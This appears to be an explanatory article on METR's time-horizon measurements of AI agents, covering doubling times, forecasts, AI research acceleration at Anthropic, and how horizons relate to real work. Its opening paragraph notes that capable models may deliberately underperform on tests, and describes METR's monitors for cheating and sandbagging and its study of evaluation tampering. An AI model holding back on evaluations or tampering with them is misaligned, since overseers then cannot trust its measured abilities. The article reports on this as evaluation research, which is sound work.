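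An upper bound also requires the failures to be genuine, because a test that relies on failure to show safety is the kind a model could most easily defeat by failing on purpose. In its report for December to February, METR noted that capable models may moderate their performance during tests. It had improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance, and had begun to study how well models can reason about tampering with an evaluation. METR did not report that Mythos 5 had held back.

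### Why not just write longer tasks?

METR had known since 2025 that it needed longer tasks. One obstacle is the cost of measuring how long people take to do them. Experts for TH2 cost $200–350 an hour, so a single attempt at a 40-hour task costs $8,000–14,000, and one at a month-long task (167 working hours) costs roughly $33,000–58,000.

Each task needs more than one human attempt because skilled people differ so much in speed. Nguyen and Fithian put the usual number at about four for METR's existing tasks. At that rate, measuring 31 tasks of 40 hours each would cost between $1 million and $1.7 million in experts' time alone. TH1.1 has the same number of tasks of eight hours or more. Many of the attempts would also fail, and failed attempts don't count towards the human time. Each expert would have to give up a full working week, which rules out many people with demanding jobs.

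The cheaper option is to ask an expert how long the task would take. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the human times in TH1.1 are already expert estimates, and the share is much higher among the long tasks. If estimates for longer tasks are no better than METR's existing ones, a task labelled 100 hours could easily take 25 hours or 400.

Long tasks are also hard to score automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists automatic scoring among five systematic differences METR has acknowledged between its tasks and real ones. A program can only score a task if someone has specified exactly what counts as success. That is easy enough for a function that must return the right number, but for a month of work it means either writing a very long specification or reducing the project to a few things a program can check.

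Precise specifications also make tasks easier for AIs. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need little novel thinking. The post also cites METR's speculation about why agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on TH1.1. METR suggested that MirrorCode's tasks "provide a precise, checkable specification", that AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

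According to Cotra, by March agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a machine can run) and had moved a large game to a new platform. The results were imperfect, but each job would have taken a person weeks or months. Cotra thought that agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified work like this, when METR's estimate for the best model was 12 hours.

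If METR extends the suite with precisely specified projects, the time horizon could jump because the new tasks suit AIs, even if no model has improved. If it leaves the instructions looser, people have to grade the work, and it becomes harder to tell a weak model from a badly written task. When Mythos 5 misinterprets a nuanced instruction, for instance, someone has to decide whether a competent person would have understood it. METR had already dropped or rewritten tasks in the old suite because their instructions were confusing, and someone writing a longer task has many more chances to leave something out.

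### Is a month-long task really one task?

Even with unlimited money, METR might struggle to find long tasks that can't be split into many short ones. It does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, and Cotra argues that people can split up most very long projects similarly.

Several people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they keep affecting one another, so one person working alone would probably finish it fastest. But on a month-long job, a team can write a design document, split the work into pieces and build them in parallel. Projects that take years of labour are almost always organised this way.

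If that were the whole story, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on a project of any size. Some copies would manage the project, others would do the pieces, and good records would mean that no copy had to remember the whole project. The time horizon would then stop being a useful measure at around two working weeks, because longer tasks would be no harder.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People do better work when they understand a project's wider purpose, and written plans capture that only partly. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without that understanding might itself take two months. But AIs are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than any human team would, so Cotra expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

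One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year but a big team three weeks would count as a three-week task. This accounts for work that can be divided among people, but a team's time would be even harder to measure than one person's, because METR can't realistically hire a large team to attempt each task.

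Another option is to drop human time as the measure and use item-response theory alone, as Epoch AI's index does. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the resulting scores are harder to interpret than hours of human work, and this approach also needs hard tasks.

### Fewer and harder tests

METR usually did a thousand or so runs on a large suite of tasks, but it used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and wanted evidence on whether AI was dramatically accelerating AI research at Anthropic, or would do so with the new model.

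One of the five was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A task like this avoids part of the saturation problem because better models can keep finding faster ways to train, rather than all reaching the same pass mark. But the result is a training speed, and converting it into a length of human work would require knowing how long experts take to find improvements of the same size.

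Another task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning with a dataset of rated arguments. It has little to do with the programming that makes up most of METR's original suite.

The arrangement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This gave Anthropic more influence over the wording than readers of an independent test might expect, although METR could have withheld approval.

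### The November report

On 20 November 2026, METR presented new evidence about public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The report covers the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, a narrower range than software work in general but much broader than passing automatically scored programming tasks.

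METR still measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, but it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

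The continued exponential growth is good evidence that the models' progress did not stall just beyond the old suite's longest tasks. The exact horizons are less certain because they depend on METR's estimates of how long the new tasks take people. If METR misestimated all its task lengths by the same factor of 2.3, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, the whole line on the graph would shift but its slope would stay the same. But if METR overestimated only the longest tasks by that factor, the newest models' horizons would be too high by more than one doubling.

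In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially once a suite grew to include longer tasks. One of their plots compares how long each task takes humans with how difficult it is for AIs, which would reveal any range of lengths where longer tasks are no harder. Another shows each model's predicted success at every task length. This second plot remains useful when the suite's tasks are too easy to show at what length a model's success rate falls to 50%. METR might still be able to say, for example, that the model completes 70% of eight-hour tasks. Kinniment and colleagues' report includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

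### Designing tests and judging arguments

In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is realistic AI research that METR's staff are well qualified to judge. A model that did it well could also help METR fill its shortage of hard tasks.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for METR to want to use it. On that reading, the models improved rapidly, from plainly inadequate to marginal in about a year.

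In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task tests the ability to recognise a good argument, which researchers need constantly, for example when they choose which of several plausible ideas deserves a month of work.

Testing this kind of judgment takes much less work if people rate the arguments in advance, because a program can then compare a model's scores with theirs. But this makes the raters the standard, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. This matters little while models are below the human level, but it would make the test less useful once they caught up.

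Training methods may explain part of the gap between models' coding and their judgment. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a program can check each attempt immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction works, and even then people may disagree. Models therefore get far less of this training in judgment. OpenAI reported a similar pattern that week. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

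Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR can run a model on an automatically scored task six times overnight, whereas a researcher has to read and judge every evaluation a model designs. To plot a trend like the one on its original graph, METR would need many such judgments, made to the same standard over several generations of models.

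## Did the result show that AI progress had sped up?

The result did not show on its own that AI progress had sped up, because Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon fits both METR's long-run trend and a trend almost twice as fast. The case for a speed-up depends on the whole series of models since 2023 and on evidence that arrived after Opus 4.5.

### One result and two trend lines

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 222 days later. On the original task suite, METR put o3's 50% horizon at 94 minutes in its January 2026 figures. If horizons double every D days, the best model 222 days later should have a horizon of:

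94 × 2^(222 ÷ D) minutes

METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, a trend that predicts about 206 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. For models since 2024, it estimated a doubling time of 109 days, which predicts about 386 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes, but the confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes covers both predictions, so the result alone does not show whether progress had sped up.

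Taken literally, the rise from 94 minutes for o3 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in 222 days is a doubling every 137 days. Using the two ends of the Opus 4.5 interval instead gives doubling times of 59 days and more than two and a half years. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because an unrepresentative set of tasks would shift both models' estimates in the same direction. But the two predictions differ by less than a factor of two, so even a much smaller error could hide the difference between them.

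The answer also depends heavily on the starting model. The table repeats the calculation for four models, using METR's estimates on its original suite (TH1) and its enlarged one (TH1.1):

| Starting model | Days before Opus 4.5 | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 273 | 115 days | 113 days |
| o3 | 222 | 137 days | 158 days |
| GPT-5 | 109 | 102 days | 188 days |
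| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 | 7 days | 12 days |

The last row compares two companies' models released in the same week, so it measures the gap between the companies rather than the speed of progress. The GPT-5 row is more troubling, because someone who measured from GPT-5 would have found rapid acceleration in December and almost none in January, after METR changed the tasks.

The result counted against Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion in August 2025 that o3 might have been a one-time bump, with progress after o3 closer to the historical average. On the original suite, horizons had doubled about every 200 days between o3 and GPT-5. Opus 4.5 brought the average doubling time since o3 down to 137 days, which made a return to the old pace less likely. On the enlarged suite, the slowdown doesn't appear, because the doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 is also 137 days.

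### Which doubling time?

METR has published several doubling times, and they differ by more than a factor of two. The right-hand column shows the factor by which the best models' horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6 times |
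| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | not given | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | not given | 17 times |
| November 2026 report | includes newer, longer tasks | 3.6 months | 2.1–4.9 months | 10 times |

METR also calculated a long-run trend using TH1.1 estimates where it had them and TH1 estimates for the oldest models. The doubling time was again 196 days, but the points fitted a straight line slightly less well, as would be expected if growth had sped up.

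On the original suite, the interval for models since 2023 includes 196 days, so those results are compatible with no speed-up. The TH1.1 interval ends at 161 days, so it excludes 196. The estimates since 2024 are lower still, but they depend on few models and on a starting date that people chose after seeing where the line seemed to bend. Choosing the date freely usually makes it possible to find a stretch that looks faster than average.

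The November estimate is better evidence because it includes models that didn't exist when people first suspected a speed-up. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, and even the upper end of their interval, 4.9 months, is well below the long-run figure of about 6.4 months. They extrapolate to a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. The March 2025 paper had projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031, more than a year later.

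Extending the November line backwards at the same rate, doubling every 3.6 months, gives a horizon of between four and five hours in late November 2025. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours. A year later, the record that surprised so many people looks roughly consistent with that steady trend.

Some people had expected the fast growth to fade. In early 2026, one forum user attributed it to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicted a gradual return to seven-month doublings once that training took up a sizeable share of AI companies' computing budgets. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown, but a modest one is hard to rule out because the tasks changed.

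### Why the tasks tilt the line

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 mostly because METR changed the tasks. The sets of models also differed slightly, with 17 record-setting models in the old data (TH1) and 11 in the new (TH1.1). The trend line became steeper because older models' estimates fell and recent models' rose. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. About four-fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4's estimate falling from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the rest comes from Opus 4.5's rising from 289 minutes to 320.

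That old model's horizon also lies in the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where estimates shift easily. The choice of a few short tasks can therefore change the doubling time as much as adding a new model can.

Errors in timing the tasks matter less. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of baseliners and guessed task lengths, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changes less because an error that affects every model equally leaves the slope of the trend unchanged, and an error in only the newest model's horizon is spread over the six or seven doublings since GPT-4.

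METR suspects that errors in the lengths of its longest tasks might inflate the leading models' horizons enough to justify a 30% reduction. Reducing Opus 4.5's horizon by that much removes about half a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 151 days to 164, or by about 9%. The March 2026 correction to METR's curve fitting, which METR says lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, changes the doubling time even less.

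The one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. If it did, the true growth would be faster than METR has measured.

This evidence makes it fairly safe to say that horizons on METR's kind of task have been doubling every three to five months. It is less safe to infer that AI in general has accelerated. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures and found one on three, all of which mainly test programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately trained their models on these subjects, where answers are easy to check. The exception was WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a speed-up there.

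A more basic objection applies to any claim about the speed of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Without one, it is unclear whether a model was a "big leap" or a small step. Doubling times avoid the problem only if each doubling of task length is equally significant, but Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that the doublings between two and 30 minutes were unusually easy. If so, progress since GPT-5 is more impressive than the graph suggests, because recent models achieved their doublings on the harder part of the scale.

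### Is growth faster than exponential?

If horizons grow exponentially, every doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the horizon can become infinite on a definite date. *AI 2027* used a superexponential curve.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, distinguishes between two ways for a model to improve. It can have a higher baseline, so that it succeeds more often at every task length, or a better slope, so that its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. METR's formula shows why this matters. Suppose a series of models all succeed on 95% of one-minute tasks and differ only in the slope of their success curves:

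| Slope per doubling | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 30 minutes |
| 0.5 | about 1 hour |
| 0.4 | about 2 hours 45 minutes |
| 0.3 | about 15 hours |
| 0.2 | about 450 hours |

Each step in the table is the same size, but the horizon first doubles, then nearly triples, then grows more than fivefold, then thirtyfold. It would be infinite at a slope of zero. Raising the baseline steadily produces only ordinary exponential growth, because with the slope fixed at 0.5, every extra 0.5 of log-odds doubles the horizon.

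In METR's December results, Opus 4.5's success rate appeared to fall more slowly as tasks got longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's did. The slope of its curve was about 0.41, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If that reflected a real change in how well models sustain long work, it would be a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth in the length of tasks they can complete.

The evidence for that reading weakened within weeks. On TH1.1, the two models' horizons imply slopes of 0.47 and 0.55, so about half the gap disappeared when METR changed the tasks. The shared-slope curve, which gave METR its best predictions, would mean that Opus 4.5 only had a higher baseline. A few successes on long tasks can also flatten a model's whole curve, a weakness METR acknowledged in January.

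METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 give some support to the other side. The 50% horizon was 14 hours 30 minutes and the 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes, which implies a slope of only 0.37. Two flat curves in a row from the same company are more suggestive than one. But METR's experiment with Opus 4.6's results showed that a few failures on easy tasks can flatten a curve considerably, so the question remains open.

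The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* extends the slope argument by comparing the AI with people at each task length instead of using a fixed success rate, because people also succeed less often on longer tasks. A model's horizon is then the task length at which its success curve meets the human one. If the two curves have almost the same slope, they meet only at an extremely long task length, in this case more than 800,000 years. If the slopes are equal and the AI's curve starts higher, they never meet.

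On METR's data, the method first predicted that AI would reach human level in early 2026, and a stronger human baseline moved the date to late 2026. The author does not believe the prediction, but offers it as a reason to think that METR's fixed success rates understate the pace of progress towards human level. The human curve is the weak point, because METR's baseliners often gave up on long tasks for reasons other than difficulty, which makes people look worse at long tasks than they are. The author agrees that METR needs better baselines.

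Thomas Kwa has objected that such forecasts depend on a parameter with very little data behind it. In the simplest superexponential model, that parameter is how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If the horizon starts at five hours and first doubles in four months, doublings of equal length bring it to one working month after about 20 months and one working year (2,000 hours) after about 35. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches those milestones after about 16 and 24 months and becomes infinite after 40. If the reduction is 5%, it becomes infinite after 80.

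Past results can hardly distinguish a constant doubling time from one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling. Over four doublings, that reduction makes the last one only 27% shorter than the first, and METR's estimates for single models are uncertain by far more than that. Moss confirmed the problem by fitting four different growth curves to the TH1.1 results. All four predicted success rates with almost identical accuracy but gave very different forecasts. Adding one more model to the graph, whether Opus 4.5 or its successor, could not have shown whether progress was speeding up.

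### How the forecasts did

The November 2026 trend offers a rough check on forecasts made around the time of the Opus 4.5 result. METR's extrapolation to 200 hours in July 2027 implies a horizon of 50 to 65 hours at the end of 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | 50% horizon expected at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | August 2025 | about 18 hours, from a 170-day doubling time |
| METR staff poll | late 2025 | a little over 20 hours |
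| Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Ajeya Cotra | March 2026 | over 100 hours |

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. When GPT-5's horizon was measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, he expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years and to reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. He also lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

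Greenblatt's forecast did well at first. Counting from GPT-5, it implied a horizon of about 3 hours 35 minutes for a record-setting model released when Opus 4.5 was. METR's December estimate for Opus 4.5 was higher, but on the enlarged task suite the same calculation gives 5 hours 34 minutes, and METR measured 5 hours 20 minutes. Later models exceeded the forecast. METR's November trend line reaches a horizon of two working weeks (80 hours) in about February 2027, some ten months earlier than Greenblatt expected.

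Shortly before the Opus 4.5 result, a METR researcher ran a very rough poll of colleagues. On average, the 12 who answered one question gave a 68% chance that the best 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and the 10 who answered another gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. The researcher put the implied median a little above 20 hours, and a forum user replied, "This would be way above-trend??" The user was right, because reaching 20 hours from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes takes nearly three doublings, and the seven-month trend would give only about two by the end of 2026.

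The November line passes 16 hours in about June 2026 and 32 hours around the end of September. If that line is right, METR's staff were too cautious, even though they predicted faster growth than the trend. But they were right to doubt that anyone would get a clear answer. They thought there was about a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report, mainly because it lacked long tasks.

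Cotra's January forecast started from Opus 4.5. Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend would lead to a task length of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but raised the median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. The 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

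At the end of the year, the November line is above Cotra's January range and below the March figure. This doesn't mean the March forecast failed, because METR cannot measure horizons of that length precisely and a trend line doesn't give the best model's score. Opus 4.5 led forecasters to add only a few hours to the old trend. They abandoned that trend only after another model came out less than three months later.

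### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The strongest claim of a speed-up came in November 2026 and was not based on the time-horizon graph. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how it trains models, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times.

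The main public evidence is the AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't verify much of the conclusion, and METR says its researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence they saw.

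The scores of released models alone could also mean that progress continued at the old rate, apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Mowshowitz says the scores of unreleased models rule that out. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. That would be a smaller speed-up than the headline figure.

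METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working for this to be true. (Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted material.) The argument has four steps:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If methods had supplied half the earlier growth, for instance, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
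2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of the improvement, or between four and nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.
4. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times from internal models, which is surprisingly close.

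The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. The second step is especially sensitive to its assumptions. If experiments matter more than labour, the required boost is far larger, which makes it harder to believe that AI is the main cause.

Forecasters took the assessment far more seriously than they had taken Opus 4.5. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimates put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, a co-author, had until then given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. He and his co-authors all now expect this to happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

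OpenAI has published data that point the same way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses how well 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text from the company's own codebase. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This change came after Opus 4.5's release and in another company's models, so it isn't evidence of whether Opus 4.5 was ahead of trend.

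*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports other internal data from OpenAI, in which the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted.

METR's own graph doesn't clearly show a doubled pace either. If the pace of progress had doubled everywhere in October 2025 and time horizons had sped up equally, horizons that used to double every 89 to 131 days would now double every 45 to 65. METR's November estimate of the doubling time for public models is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and even the low end of its interval is 64 days. Both findings can still be right, because Anthropic's best models are not public, its rivals may not have sped up as much, and an index that combines many tests need not rise at the same rate as time horizons on software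 tasks.

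## What does a five-hour time horizon say about real work?

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours from tasks that suit a newcomer who works alone, with a clear goal and a program to check the answer. Few jobs are like that, and models generally do worse as the work moves away from those conditions. The horizon therefore does not mean that Opus 4.5 could do half of an experienced programmer's five-hour jobs.

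### A newcomer's five hours

METR's human times come from people who have never seen the code before. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

At those ratios, Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 4.9 hours is equivalent to between 16 minutes and an hour of a maintainer's work. The ratio could be quite different elsewhere, because there were few issues and they all came from one organisation. It should be smaller for work that requires little knowledge of the project, such as a short standalone script. An employer can also narrow the gap by writing down what insiders know, but that takes an insider's time.

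### Unclear goals and no colleagues

Kwa and colleagues also scored METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources, novelty, and an environment that changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. They struggled particularly when they had no feedback on whether they were on the right track, or when they had to find information for themselves.

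However, models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. Messiness seems to shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. This evidence covers only models up to early 2025 and tasks in METR's suite, and METR describes even the messier ones as much "cleaner" than most paid work.

Every task in the suite is also self-contained. An employee can ask a manager what a customer wants, but none of METR's tasks involves talking to a person. METR says this makes very long horizons hard to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all, and we can't tell which from these tasks.

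### When people judge the whole result

Automatic scoring matters more than one might expect. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests for those issues 38% of the time. Its success curve on METR's suite predicts about 43% for a task of 1.3 hours, so by this standard the issues were about as hard as METR's own tasks. METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and found none that a maintainer could accept as it was.

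Four of the 15 attempts had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. One had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four acceptable, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole job. The average estimate across all 15 attempts was 42 minutes.

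A score of 0 out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 20%, and the repair times are rough guesses by people who did not write the original code. The two projects also have stricter standards than most software, and METR used a basic scaffold. But later models still had the problem. In March 2026, METR reported in a note that maintainers would not accept many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing faults in real software.

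Newer models also fall short when people judge them on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

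### From mathematics to making coffee

METR's headline horizons cover mostly software, and horizons in other fields can be far shorter. When METR applied the same method elsewhere, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to read a screen and click on things, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models were bad at interpreting images. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon for these tasks would be between three and seven minutes.

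Physical tasks are even harder for models. METR's list of limitations puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes, although its horizon on METR's software tasks was two hours or more. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields it studied, so the gaps may be better understood as delays. A 40- to 100-fold gap is between five and seven doublings. If visual horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's November 2026 estimate suggests for AI research tasks, they would reach Opus 4.5's software horizon in a year and a half to two years. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, it would take three years or more. Nobody has shown that the faster rate applies outside software, and AI companies have trained their models less in those other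 fields.

In some kinds of work, a task's length may not predict whether a model will succeed. SWE-Lancer contains about 1,400 freelance programming jobs that paid a total of more than $1 million. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes, but OpenAI found that price did not predict success. METR's list of limitations includes this comment on the result: "I still don't know why this is."

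### When does handing over a task save time?

A 50% success rate can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how easily someone can spot and fix the failures. Suppose a programmer could do a task by hand in five hours, and an agent has a 50% chance of doing it. The programmer spends 15 minutes writing instructions and then has to check the result, because a failed attempt can look like a successful one. The expected time is:

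instructions + checking + (chance of failure × time to put a failure right)

If a failed attempt is worthless, a programmer has to do the whole task by hand, but if it is nearly right, they might repair it in two hours.

| Time to check | Time to put a failure right | Expected total | Compared with five hours by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes | saves 3 hours 15 minutes |
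| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes | saves 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours | 3 hours 45 minutes | saves 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 5 hours | 5 hours 15 minutes | loses 15 minutes |

The agent has the same time horizon in every row, so whether it saves three hours or wastes 15 minutes depends entirely on how long checking and repairs take.

The table also underestimates the time needed, because it assumes that a successful attempt needs no further work. METR's review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code found that even attempts that passed the tests needed repairs, which would take about a third of the time a human needs for the whole task. For a five-hour task, that is 1 hour 40 minutes. Half the attempts succeed, so repairs add an average of 50 minutes to every row. The saving in the third row falls to 25 minutes, and the loss in the last row grows to more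 than an hour.

Mistakes that nobody notices can matter even more. Suppose the programmer catches nine failures in ten, so that one task in 20 is delivered with a hidden fault, and each fault takes 100 hours to fix later. This adds an average of five hours per task, which is as long as doing the task by hand. With an agent that succeeded 98% of the time, hidden faults would add only 12 minutes.

METR says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. Even an 80% horizon doesn't show whether a model is reliable enough for such work, since 80% is too low a standard and METR's 80% figures depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

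METR also warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so helping it will take longer each time. To convert a horizon into time saved, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and coding by hand. Measuring that requires detailed records such as screen recordings, which METR's task suite doesn't provide.

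### Do people work faster with AI?

METR has also measured whether AI saves people time. In its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on real issues in their own projects, and METR randomly chose which issues they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer with AI (METR now rounds this to 20%), though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

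The slowdown surprised people because the best model of the time had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and many of the issues took about that long. METR reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code partly to explain the slowdown, and took the 18 issues from the same trial. On average, an issue took a maintainer 78 minutes, and repairing the agent's attempt would have taken 42. Handing an issue to the agent would therefore save time only if writing the instructions and checking the code took less than 36 minutes in total. The developers in the trial did not simply hand issues over, so this can explain only part of the slowdown.

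METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the method. The main problem was that many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how much time they spent on each task.

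According to METR, some developers who did take part held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Without the keenest users and the most suitable tasks, the raw data probably understated the speed-up. In February 2026, METR concluded that recent models materially speed developers up, which reverses the 2025 result, but it had no reliable estimate of the size of the speed-up.

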